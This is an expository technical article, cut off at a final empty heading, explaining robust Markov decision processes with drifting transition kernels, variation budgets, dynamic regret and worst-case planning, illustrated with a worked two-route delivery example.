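# Robust Markov decision processes with drifting dynamics and variation budgets

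## What is a robust Markov decision process, and what does drift mean in one?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice. At each step an agent observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. The model grew out of operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, where it was often applied to inventory management. It is now also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from the rewards they receive. A *robust* MDP is used when the planner does not know the probabilities exactly. The planner specifies a set of possible probabilities and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result over that set.

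The probabilities may be unknown because data is scarce or because they change over time. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) gives the example of a production line where the time each task takes depends on the workers' fatigue and the quality of the materials, which vary over time and are not in the model. *Drift* means any such change in the probabilities or the rewards, gradual or sudden. No method can guarantee much if drift is unlimited, so theorists limit it, usually with a *variation budget*, a cap on the total change over the whole run.

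Two lines of research are relevant to this problem, and they developed largely separately. Robust planning is pessimistic and maximises the worst-case return. Non-stationary reinforcement learning studies how to learn while the environment drifts, mostly with optimistic algorithms that are designed to minimise the reward lost relative to an agent that always knew the current dynamics.

### The model, and two routes

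*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function, a starting distribution and a *transition kernel*. The kernel is a table with one row for each state-action pair, and the entry $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A kernel that changes with time is written $p_t$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may use everything the agent has seen so far, but a *stationary* policy uses only the current state.

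For example, suppose an agent makes one delivery per step and can take either of two routes. The safe route has a fixed probability of 0.6 of succeeding, while the shortcut succeeds with probability $p_t$, which starts at 0.9 and may drift. The state, "on time" or "late", records how the last trip went, and the agent earns 1 for every step it begins in "on time" and 0 otherwise. The last trip doesn't affect the next one. The rewards never change, so all the drift is in the kernel.

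The *return* of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect in total. Over an endless run the usual choice is the discounted return,

$$R(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and start the agent in "late". Always taking the safe route is then worth 5.4, and always taking the shortcut is worth 8.1 if its success probability stays at 0.9. An agent that knows the kernel, and knows that it will stay put, takes the shortcut.

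### Planning against a set of kernels

Now suppose the planner knows only that the shortcut succeeds with some probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The kernels that fit this description form the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$, and the robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, p).$$

At the bottom of the range the shortcut is worth 4.5, less than the safe route's 5.4, so the robust planner takes the safe route. If the shortcut is still at 0.9, the safe route is worth 2.7 less than the shortcut. With a narrower set, say 0.7 to 0.9, the same planner would take the shortcut. The planner's route therefore depends heavily on the set, and the max-min formula does not specify how to choose it. Grand-Clément suggests confidence intervals around the observed frequencies, wider where there are fewer observations.

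People often read the formula as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an opponent, "nature", then picks the kernel that is worst for that policy. Imagining this opponent is a way to get a guarantee that holds for every kernel in the set.

The theory took its present form in the early 2000s, though Satia and Lave had already studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report later published as a journal article (Iyengar, 2005), criticized the practice of estimating transition probabilities from historical data and then computing a policy as if the estimates were exact, because the best policy can be quite sensitive to errors in them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) raised the same concern in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both found that the standard method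 for solving an MDP, working backwards from the last step, still works if each step uses the worst-case transition probabilities, and that the extra computation is modest. The result requires the set of possible transition probabilities to be *rectangular*, meaning roughly that the choice of probabilities at one state does not restrict the choice at another.

Robust Markov decision processes were not introduced to model drift, but one version does. In the conference paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguished a nature that picks one kernel and keeps it from a nature that may pick a new kernel at every step. The second is a very permissive model of drift, because the only constraint is that each kernel lie in the uncertainty set. The shortcut's probability could go from 0.9 to 0.5 and back on consecutive trips, forever.

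### Measuring how much the kernel moves

To limit drift more tightly than that, one needs a measure of change. The usual one is the *L1 distance* between two probability distributions, the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\lVert p - q \rVert_1 = \sum_{s'} \lvert p(s') - q(s') \rvert.$$

If the shortcut's success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of "on time" drops by 0.3 and the probability of "late" rises by 0.3, so the distance is 0.6. In general, a fall of $x$ gives a distance of $2x$, and no two distributions are more than 2 apart.

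This distance is convenient because it controls how much the change can matter. Csáji and Monostori proved that if two discounted MDPs differ only in their kernels, their optimal values differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \max_{s,a}\ \lVert p_1(\cdot \mid s,a) - p_2(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost in absolute value. An earlier bound, which used the largest change in any single entry of the kernel, had the number of states as an extra factor. The newer one can still be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall of 0.01 in the shortcut changes the optimal value by 0.09, while the bound allows 1.8. The slack is there for problems in which one unlucky transition strands the agent somewhere bad for a long time, which cannot happen to the delivery agent.

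The first papers on slowly varying MDPs used the L1 distance to limit how much the kernel may change. *MDPs in Varying Environments*, part of a 2002 paper by Szita and colleagues, defines an ε-stationary MDP as one whose kernel stays within L1 distance ε of a fixed base kernel at every state, action and step. Csáji and Monostori let the costs vary too, and required closeness only in the long run, so finitely many large deviations are allowed. In both settings, standard learning algorithms end up near the optimal value of the base model, with an error proportional to the permitted deviation.

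A variation budget limits something else, namely the total distance the kernel travels. The standard definition for MDPs comes from Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ \max_{s,a}\ \lVert p_{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - p_t(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1, \qquad B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ \max_{s,a}\ \lvert r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a) \rvert .$$

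The kernel's variation budget takes the largest change in any state-action pair's row at each step and adds these changes up over the run. The reward budget works the same way.

The sum counts all movement in the kernel, even changes that are later reversed. If the shortcut's success probability falls by 0.3 and later recovers, each move adds 0.6, for a total of 1.2, even though the kernel ends where it started. Because the sum includes only the largest change at each step, simultaneous changes add less than the same changes made on separate steps. If there are two shortcuts and both probabilities fall by 0.3, the total is 0.6 when they fall on the same step and 1.2 when they fall on different steps.

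Staying close to a base kernel and moving little in total are different conditions. Suppose the shortcut alternates between 0.90 and 0.88 for 1,000 steps. It stays within an ε of 0.02 around a base of 0.89, but each step adds 0.04 to the total change, so it needs a budget of about 40. Now suppose it drops once from 0.9 to 0.3 and stays there. That uses only 1.2 of the budget, yet every base kernel is at least 0.6 away from one of the two values. A variation budget suits an environment that changes a few times, or slowly in one direction, and then stays fixed, but it describes harmless jitter poorly.

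The idea of a budget came from a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown average payouts. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, capped the total movement of the average payouts, an idea they credit to their own earlier *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013). They wanted a middle ground between the classical theory, in which average payouts never change, and the main alternative, in which an adversary sets the payouts at will on every round. A budget permits both smooth change and sudden shocks, and the change can be spread evenly over the run or all happen early.

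As in the bandit version, the MDP version assumes that the drift does not depend on what the agent does. The shortcut may get worse because of roadworks, but not because the agent keeps using it.

### Dynamic regret

With drift in the picture, it is no longer obvious what counts as doing well. The older yardstick, *static regret*, compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best policy for each moment. Cheung and colleagues define it as

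$$\text{Dyn-Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\{ \rho_t^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t,a_t)] \right\},$$

where $\rho_t^*$ is the best long-run average reward obtainable if the kernel and rewards of step $t$ stayed frozen for ever. For the delivery agent $\rho_t^*$ is simply the larger of 0.6 and $p_t$.

Suppose the shortcut's success probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3 halfway through a run of 1,000 steps, and the agent takes it every time. It can expect about 600 successes. Always taking the safe route would also have given 600, so the static regret is zero. But switching to the safe route when the probability dropped would have given 750, so the dynamic regret is 150. As *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) points out, dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, and the two are equal when the same policy is best throughout.

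The budget in this example is 1.2. If the shortcut had slid steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 over the whole run, the budget would still have been 1.2, but the same agent would have lost only about 75. If the shortcut had collapsed at step 100, the loss would have been 270. So the budget alone does not determine how much a given agent loses. Theorists prove upper limits on regret that hold for every pattern of drift the budget allows.

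The benchmark has an awkward feature. In a bandit the sum of the $\rho_t^*$ is exactly what an all-knowing gambler could expect to earn. In an MDP it need not be, because the agent's present state depends on what it did under earlier kernels, and a policy that foresees the changes might even beat the sum. Cheung and colleagues show that no policy can beat it by more than

$$4(D_{\max}+1)\sqrt{(B_r + 2 D_{\max} B_p)\,T}.$$

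Here $D_{\max}$, the *diameter*, is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, at the worst moment of the run. It is 2.5 for the two routes. With a budget of 1.2, the formula gives about 1,080 for a run of 1,000 steps, which is no restriction because the total reward cannot exceed 1,000. Over a million steps it gives about 34,000, or 3.4% of the run. The benchmark is reasonable for long runs with little drift. The general argument does not establish this for short runs, although in this example the benchmark happens to be right to within one step's reward.

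### Acting on the worst case or the best case

The delivery example also shows why the two traditions can act in opposite ways on the same evidence. Given the range 0.5 to 0.9, the robust planner assumes 0.5 and takes the safe route, while an optimist assumes 0.9 and takes the shortcut. Iyengar wrote down both calculations over the same uncertainty set and noted that his results also hold for the optimistic one if the minimum over kernels is replaced by a maximum, but he was interested only in the cautious one.

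Optimism is justified because the agent can learn from what it tries, though it may be reckless for a single irreversible decision. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes "optimism in the face of uncertainty" as acting greedily on favourable estimates. The algorithm UCRL2 does this for MDPs. It computes confidence intervals for every entry of the model, finds the most favourable MDP within them and follows the best policy for that MDP. If the shortcut is good, the agent earns more reward. If it isn't, the agent soon collects data showing this, and the interval shrinks. The robust planner on the safe route gets no such data, so it will not find out that the shortcut is fine, or that a shortcut which once failed has recovered.

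Drift weakens this justification because data become outdated. Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting, since more observations make an estimate less noisy, but the older ones may no longer be accurate. For example, suppose a learner uses the shortcut that drops to 0.3 after step 500 on every trip, and averages all its experience. Its average is still 0.8 a hundred trips after the drop, and doesn't fall to 0.6 until the run ends at step 1,000. The learner therefore never sees a reason to switch, and suffers the full regret of 150.

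The labels "pessimistic" and "optimistic" describe how the agents act, but both traditions prove worst-case guarantees, on the return in robust planning and on the regret in bandit and reinforcement learning theory. Besbes and colleagues, for example, call the collection of payout sequences that fit the budget a "temporal uncertainty set", and they measure an algorithm by its regret on the worst sequence in it.

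Because of that difference, someone who has to run a system under drift needs both. Dynamic regret is a total, so it can be small despite a long string of failures right after a change, as long as the rest of the run makes up for them. In some applications, nothing does. A robust plan protects against such failures, but only if the uncertainty set still contains the true kernel, and the classical theory takes the set as given. Researchers in non-stationary reinforcement learning have studied questions such as how fast old data lose their value, and so how wide the set should be today. Work that combines the two approaches is fairly rare. In an early attempt, *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) plan for the worst evolution of a kernel whose speed of change is limited. However, their planner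 receives the correct current kernel at every step, so it never has to learn one from outdated data.

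## Does it matter if the dynamics may change at every step?

For the uncertainty sets that most of the robust literature uses, the planner's guarantee is exactly the same whether the kernel is unknown but fixed or an adversary, called "nature", may pick a new one from the set at every step, even though nature has many more options in the second case. The guarantee can get worse when the set ties different rows of the kernel together.

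### Rectangular sets

In the strictest sense, a set is rectangular (or *sa-rectangular*) if it consists of a separate set of possible rows $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for each state-action pair, and every combination of those rows is allowed:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

A weaker version, *s-rectangularity*, lets the rows for different actions in one state depend on each other, but not the rows of different states. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an inventory problem. Demand is uncertain but does not depend on how much the shop orders. An sa-rectangular set still allows demand to be low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. An s-rectangular set can require the same demand distribution for every order size.

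Planners put up with this pessimism because it makes the problem solvable. With an sa-rectangular set, the guaranteed value $u(s)$ of starting in state $s$ is the unique solution of the robust Bellman equation,

$$u(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,u(s') \Big],$$

and a computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. In the delivery example, with the shortcut's success probability between 0.5 and 0.9, the solution is 6.4 for "on time" and 5.4 for "late". From "late", the safe route gives 0.9 × (0.6 × 6.4 + 0.4 × 5.4) = 5.4, and the shortcut at its worst gives 5.31.

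Without any assumption on the uncertainty set, computing the worst-case return of even one given stationary policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that among convex sets (those that contain every mixture of their members), only rectangular ones allow dynamic programming for all possible rewards.

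### What the adversary knows

An adversary that moves at every step can react to events, so the model has to specify what it knows. Grand-Clément describes three cases. In all of them the adversary knows every earlier state and action, but its knowledge of the current step differs:

- It sees the current state and the agent's action, and then picks the row for that pair.
- It sees the current state but not the action, and picks a row for every action in that state.
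- It sees neither, and has to pick a whole kernel from the set. Call this the blind adversary.

More information can't hurt the adversary, but it doesn't help if the set is sa-rectangular. The blind adversary can write down in advance the row it would pick for each state-action pair, and the resulting table is a kernel in the set.

If the adversary sees both the state and the action, it doesn't matter whether the uncertainty set is rectangular. Each step uses only the row for the current state-action pair, and the adversary can pick any row the set allows for that pair, so constraints between rows have no effect. The set therefore behaves like its *rectangular extension*, the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

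Which adversary is realistic depends on the application. For demand that varies from day to day, Wang and colleagues suggest an adversary whose choices depend only on the time, state and action. For an agent bidding in advertising auctions, where competitors adapt to its past bids, they suggest one that reacts to the whole history. The usual variation budgets fit the daily demand example, since they assume that drift doesn't depend on what the agent does. But Wang and colleagues show that for sa-rectangular sets, all of these adversaries and the fixed kernel give the planner the same guarantee.

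### Why a changing adversary does no extra harm

Once the agent has committed to a stationary policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the agent's state-action pairs, its actions are the rows in $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, and its aim is to minimize the agent's return. An ordinary discounted MDP always has an optimal stationary policy. For the adversary, a stationary policy picks the same row each time a given pair comes up, so it is a fixed kernel. The adversary therefore gains nothing by varying the kernel.

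The agent also can't do better with a policy that isn't stationary. Let $u$ be the solution of the robust Bellman equation, $\pi^*$ the policy that takes the maximising action in each state, and $p^*$ the kernel made of the minimising rows. Under $\pi^*$, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at least $u(s)$ at every step, whichever row the adversary picks. Summing over the run shows that $\pi^*$ secures at least $u$ against any sequence of kernels. If the kernel is $p^*$ for the whole run, the robust Bellman equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for $p^*$, so no policy, stationary or not, can earn more than $u$. The guarantee is therefore $u$ whether or not the kernel changes, and a stationary policy achieves it.

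For the same reason, learning from history has no value here. If the kernel can change freely, past observations give no information about the next kernel. If it is fixed, observations are informative, but using them cannot raise the *guarantee*, because $p^*$ sets the guarantee and the stationary policy is already optimal against $p^*$. A delivery agent that tries the shortcut once and then returns to the safe route lowers its guarantee from 5.4 to 5.31. The max-min criterion does not count what the agent would gain if the shortcut turned out to be good.

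Iyengar proved that fixed and changing adversaries are equally harmful to a stationary policy. He added, in a passage quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), that an agent facing a fixed adversary should not restrict itself to stationary policies. Wang and colleagues later proved that, for sa-rectangular sets, this restriction does not worsen the agent's worst-case performance. Iyengar's remark, however, holds for some sets in which rows are tied together.

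### Where the equivalence fails

Wang and colleagues give a simple example. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other leads to a bad state with reward −1, and the agent then returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains two kernels, one for each way of assigning the actions. If the kernel is fixed, the agent can pick an action at random, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 3.84. If the adversary can change the kernel after seeing the state, the first observation is useless, and the agent can do no better than choose at random every time, for an expected return of 0. If the adversary also sees the action, it sends the agent to the bad state every time, and the return is −4.74.

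This set is s-rectangular but not convex. Adding all the mixtures of the two kernels makes it convex, and then a fixed adversary can also hold the agent to 0 by choosing the even mixture. Both actions are equally good under that mixture, so the agent has nothing to learn. In general, fixed and changing adversaries are equally harmful for convex s-rectangular sets if the agent may randomise. Wang and colleagues point out that doctors are often not allowed to choose treatments at random. In this example, an agent that can't randomise could still limit its loss against a fixed kernel to 0.50 by alternating between the actions, but an adversary that changes the kernel can predict every choice and inflict the full loss of 4.74.

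Grand-Clément's Example 4.6 shows that convexity is not enough if rows are tied across states and the adversary is blind. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and only one action. The agent starts in $s_0$ and earns 1 when it stays in the same state and 0 when it moves. The kernel $P^1$ sends the agent to $s_0$ from either state, $P^2$ sends it to $s_1$ from either state, and the set contains these two kernels and all their mixtures.

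Suppose the kernel is fixed and sends the agent to $s_0$ with probability $\lambda$. The first step earns $\lambda$ on average. On each later step the agent stays put with probability $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, so the return is

$$\lambda + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right].$$

With γ = 0.9 this is 10 for $P^1$, 9 for $P^2$, and never less than 4.99. But an adversary that plays $P^2$ on even steps and $P^1$ on odd steps moves the agent to the other state every time, so the return is 0. The adversary can fix this whole schedule in advance.

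By alternating, the adversary gets the same effect as a single kernel that sends $s_0$ to $s_1$ and $s_1$ to $s_0$. The planner had ruled out that kernel, since the set requires both rows to be equal, but the rectangular extension contains it.

The example depends on the reward for staying put. If the reward depended only on the current state, the adversary would do best by sending the agent to the less rewarding state at every step, and a fixed kernel can do that. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove a general version of this for a class of convex sets with tied rows. The delivery example is in this class. Its shortcut has the same success probability from "on time" as from "late", so the set isn't rectangular, but the worst case is still a constant 0.5.

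Calculating the worst case for a blind adversary takes more work, because the adversary does not know the current state. It does know the previous state and action and the row it picked for them, and that row gives the probabilities of each current state. This makes its task resemble a *partially observable* MDP, in which the decision-maker sees the state incompletely and acts on a probability distribution over states, called a belief. In Example 4.6, let $b$ be the adversary's belief that the agent is in $s_0$. The smallest return it can force satisfies

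$$w(b) = \min_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \left\{ b\lambda + (1-b)(1-\lambda) + \gamma\, w(\lambda) \right\},$$

and the solution is $w(b) = \min\{b,\, 1-b\}$. The agent starts in $s_0$, so $b = 1$ and the return is 0. Since $P^1$ and $P^2$ are deterministic, the adversary always knows where the agent is, and being blind costs it nothing.

In Example 4.7 the agent does have choices, and its best policy is not stationary. The agent starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability and earns 1 only if it moves from $s_0$ to G. Both G and B are dead ends, and γ is 1/2. The blind adversary picks one of two kernels at each step:

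| State and action | Next state under $P^1$ | Next state under $P^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, action $a_1$ | G | B |
| $s_0$, action $a_2$ | B | G |
| $s_1$, either action | B | $s_0$ |

In $s_0$ the agent has to guess the kernel. In $s_1$ its action doesn't matter, since under $P^1$ the run ends and under $P^2$ the agent can guess one step later.

We solve backwards from step 1. If the agent is in $s_0$ at that step, it does best to choose each action with probability 1/2, which succeeds half the time whatever the adversary does. Let $z$ be the probability that the agent chooses $a_1$ in $s_0$ at step 0. If the adversary chooses $P^1$ at step 0, the return is $z/2$, because the agent starts in $s_0$ only half the time. If the adversary chooses $P^2$, the return is $(1-z)/2 + 1/8$, where 1/8 is the product of the probability of starting in $s_1$ (1/2), the one-step discount (1/2) and the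 probability of guessing correctly (1/2). The two returns are equal at $z = 5/8$, which guarantees 5/16.

A stationary policy has to use the same probability $x$ at both steps. The return is then $x/2$ if the adversary opens with $P^1$, and $(1-x)/2 + \min\{x,\,1-x\}/4$ if it opens with $P^2$, where the minimum appears because the adversary will exploit any imbalance at step 1. The best choice, $x = 3/5$, guarantees only 3/10. The agent wants to favour $a_1$ only at step 0, because it gets no second chance if the adversary opens with $P^1$, but a stationary policy that favours $a_1$ at step 0 must also favour it at step 1.

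The time-dependent policy uses the step number but learns nothing about the next kernel. If the kernel were fixed, being in $s_0$ at step 1 would prove that it was $P^2$, so the agent could choose $a_2$ with certainty, and the best guarantee would rise to 3/8.

### What a drift limit adds

For a rectangular set, then, a planner doesn't need to know whether or how fast the kernel will drift. But the set has to include every value the kernel might take during the run, and the planner prepares for the worst of them from the first step, even if the current kernel is known and harmless.

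A drift limit constrains how the kernel changes between steps, whether it caps the total movement, the movement in a single step or the number of deviations. The agent can therefore infer something about future dynamics from what it knows about the current ones. Suppose the shortcut is known to succeed with probability 0.9 today. It becomes worse than the safe route only if that probability falls below 0.6, which uses more than 0.6 of a variation budget. With a budget of at most 0.6, the planner can take the shortcut for the whole run. If it knew only that the probability stays between 0.5 and 0.9, it would take the safe route.

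The effect is larger in Example 4.6. Each swap between $P^1$ and $P^2$ moves a row from (1, 0) to (0, 1), an L1 distance of 2, so a budget of $B$ buys at most $B/2$ swaps. Holding the agent to zero for 1,000 steps takes 999 swaps and a budget of 1,998. With less than that, the adversary can still use mixtures. If $\lambda_t$ is the probability that the kernel at step $t$ sends the agent to $s_0$, the expected reward at every step after the first is

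$$\lambda_{t-1}\lambda_t + (1-\lambda_{t-1})(1-\lambda_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\lvert \lambda_t - \lambda_{t-1} \rvert .$$

A change of $\lvert \lambda_t - \lambda_{t-1} \rvert$ uses twice that much budget, so the total undiscounted reward over $T$ steps is at least $(T-1)/2 - B/4$. With a budget of 20, enough for ten swaps, the agent can expect at least 494 over 1,000 steps.

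## How can drift be limited, and how does a cautious planner use the limit?

Suppose the delivery planner knows that the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.9 today but will get no more data about it. The safe route succeeds with probability 0.6. How long the planner can rely on the shortcut depends on both the kind of drift limit and its size.

A *rate limit* caps the change in any single step. If the kernel can move by at most 0.01 in L1 distance per step, the shortcut's success probability can fall by at most 0.005 per step. In the worst case, it falls to the safe route's 0.6 after 60 steps, so the planner should take the shortcut 60 times and then switch to the safe route. Over 100 trips, this guarantees about 69 expected successes, compared with 60 for always taking the safe route and 65 for always taking the shortcut.

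With a variation budget of 0.2, the shortcut never falls below 0.8, so the planner can always take it. With a budget of 1.0, it can fall to 0.4, possibly in the next step, so the planner takes the safe route from the start. Neither limit can replace the other, because a rate limit of 0.01 allows a total movement of almost 10 over 1,000 steps, while a budget of 1.0 allows a change of 1.0 in one step.

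Two other limits appear in the robust planning literature. One caps the number of steps on which the kernel deviates from its normal value. The other caps how fast the physical parameters that determine the whole kernel, such as a robot's mass, can change.

| Limit | What it allows | What it rules out | What the planner has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deviations | A few bad trips, each as bad as the uncertainty set permits | A lasting change | Deviations left |
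| Rate limit | A slow slide that never stops | A sudden drop | Current kernel |
| Variation budget | One large drop, or many small moves | Endless movement | Current kernel and budget left |
| Rate limit on parameters | A slow slide in something physical | Sudden changes, and rows that move independently | Current parameters |

A *piecewise stationary* environment changes only at a limited number of unknown times. It fits inside a variation budget, since $k$ changes use at most $2k$ of the budget. A limit on the number of changes is easy to confuse with a cap on deviations, but they count differently. If the shortcut drops to 0.3 permanently, that counts as one change but as a deviation on every remaining step.

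### Counting deviations

In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) objected that rectangular sets allow the worst case everywhere at once, which rarely happens. They start from a *nominal* kernel $p^0$, the planner's best estimate, with a rectangular uncertainty set around it. The kernel may differ from $p^0$ on at most $D$ steps, and on those steps it can be any kernel in the set.

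The planner solves this by working backwards while counting the deviations left. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the reward it can guarantee from step $t$ onwards, in state $s$, with $d$ deviations remaining. If only the kernel can deviate, then for $d \ge 1$

$$v_t(s,d) = \max_a \min\Big\{ q_t(s,d,a,p^0),\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_s} q_t(s,d-1,a,p) \Big\},$$

where $q_t(s,d,a,p) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d)$. The first term is what happens if nature saves its deviation and the second is what happens if nature spends one. When $d = 0$ only the first term remains. The computing time grows in proportion to $D$, which is cheap.

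In the delivery example, suppose the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.9 on a normal trip and 0.5 on a bad one. With $n$ trips left, of which up to $d$ can be bad, the recursion guarantees an expected $0.9n - 0.4d$ or $0.6n$ successes, whichever is larger. For 100 trips with up to three bad ones, that is 88.8. The planner prefers the safe route only when more than three quarters of the remaining trips could be bad. A planner with the plain rectangular set, in which every trip could be bad, always takes the safe route and guarantees 60.

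This is the adaptive version of the model, in which nature decides as it goes when to deviate. In the non-adaptive version, nature chooses beforehand at most $D$ states to have abnormal parameters, and the planner never sees which. Nature is weaker in this version because, if an action leads to one of two states and only one may deviate, it must choose which before seeing where the agent lands. Yet the non-adaptive planning problem is NP-hard even when each state's possible parameters lie on a line between two points, although it is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. The adaptive version is easier because a single number, known to both sides, summarises the constraint.

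However, the planner has to know that number. Mannor and colleagues have in mind deviations that are obvious when they happen, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash, or events that almost never occur under the nominal kernel. Grand-Clément stresses that this is very different from ordinary robust MDPs, where the planner sees only states and actions. In that setting, one late delivery does not reveal whether the probability was 0.9 or 0.5.

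Where would $D$ come from? If the steps deviate independently and the expected number of deviations is $\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is no more than

$$\mu + \tfrac13 \log(1/\delta)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18\mu}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

For 100 days with a 5% chance of trouble each day, the formula gives a cap of 11 at 95% confidence. The exact binomial calculation gives 9, so the formula is only slightly loose. Its weak point is that it assumes the days are independent, while storms and market shocks tend to come in runs.

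Mannor and colleagues tested the method over 100 days in a simulated shop with room for 20 items and an average of 10 customers a day. On random days, 20 customers came at once in a rush. The rushes were independent, as the theory requires. When the assumed number of rushes was close to the expected number, the method's policy earned about as much as an optimal policy that took the rushes into account. Policies that assumed no rushes, or a possible rush every day, did worse.

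The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a generalisation of this idea, *k-rectangular* sets, which date from 2016. Whatever kernels the planner has seen so far, the possible kernels for future states must form one of at most $k$ sets. The planner adds a label for the current set to the state and solves the problem step by step. A cap of $D$ deviations needs $D+1$ labels. Grand-Clément notes that the planner must again observe the kernels, that $k$ can be very large for some simple-looking sets, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to infinite horizons.

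A variation budget isn't $k$-rectangular for any finite $k$, because the kernels that can still occur depend on the current kernel and the remaining budget, which both vary continuously.

### Planning with a remaining budget

The same trick of enlarging the state still works in principle. Write $d(q,p)$ for the largest L1 distance between corresponding rows of two kernels, the quantity that the variation budget adds up. Let $V_t(s,p,b)$ be the reward the planner can guarantee from step $t$ in state $s$, when $p$ was the last kernel and $b$ is the remaining budget. If the planner observes each new kernel after acting, then

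$$V_t(s,p,b) = \max_a \min_{q:\ d(q,p)\le b} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} q(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}\big(s',\,q,\,b-d(q,p)\big) \Big\}.$$

The planner can use ordinary dynamic programming, treating the problem as a game against nature. When nature changes the transition kernel, it harms the planner now but uses up part of the variation budget, which leaves less for later changes.

In the delivery example, the two extra variables reduce to one, $f = p - b/2$, the lowest probability nature can still reach. With $n$ trips left, the planner can guarantee $n$ times the larger of 0.6 and $f$, and it takes the shortcut if $f$ is at least 0.6. If the probability starts at 0.9 with a budget of 1.0, $f$ is 0.4 and the planner takes the safe route. If traffic reports then show the probability falling to 0.7 and returning to 0.9, the two moves use 0.8 of the budget, so $f$ rises to 0.8 and the planner switches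 to the shortcut. The probability is back where it started, but little of the budget remains. Past drift is reassuring only if the budget is right. Otherwise this reasoning is dangerous, because the planner grows more confident the more the environment moves.

The max-min criterion still ignores possible gains, so the robust planner takes the safe route even with the full budget of 1.0 left. A planner could instead take the shortcut and switch to the safe route as soon as it sees the shortcut's success probability fall below 0.6. Compared with always taking the safe route, this loses at most 0.2 of a successful trip in total, because the budget doesn't allow the probability to fall more than 0.2 below that threshold. If the probability stays at 0.9, the planner gains 0.3 per trip, or 300 successes over 1,000 trips.

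Budgets that measure distance from a fixed kernel are simpler to plan with. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an adversary a total amount by which it can perturb the nominal kernels over the run, and the enlarged state contains only the original state and the amount left. In a similar version by Mannor and colleagues, a small deviation counts as a fraction of a full one. In both, the amount of budget a kernel uses doesn't depend on the previous kernel, so the planner doesn't need to record the previous kernel. But a lasting change then uses up budget at every step.

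With a variation budget, the planner has to record the kernel, which makes the method computationally demanding. For the delivery agent, the kernel is a single probability. If the planner rounds it to the nearest 0.01 and the budget to the nearest 0.02, it has to consider about 5,000 combinations for each state, which is trivial. But a problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 rows with 9 free numbers each, or 360 in all, and rounding each number to one of ten values gives up to $10^{360}$ kernels. With a rate limit, the planner no longer has to record the budget, but it still has to record the kernel, so the rate limit barely helps.

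All this assumes that the planner sees the kernel. If it doesn't, it has to plan with beliefs about the kernel, and the problem becomes partially observable. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes the dilemma for a vehicle with unknown parameters. Letting the parameters change freely at every step is conservative, but treating them as fixed makes the problem drastically harder to solve. A drift limit lies between these two cases and has the same difficulty as the second.

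### Risk-Averse Tree-Search

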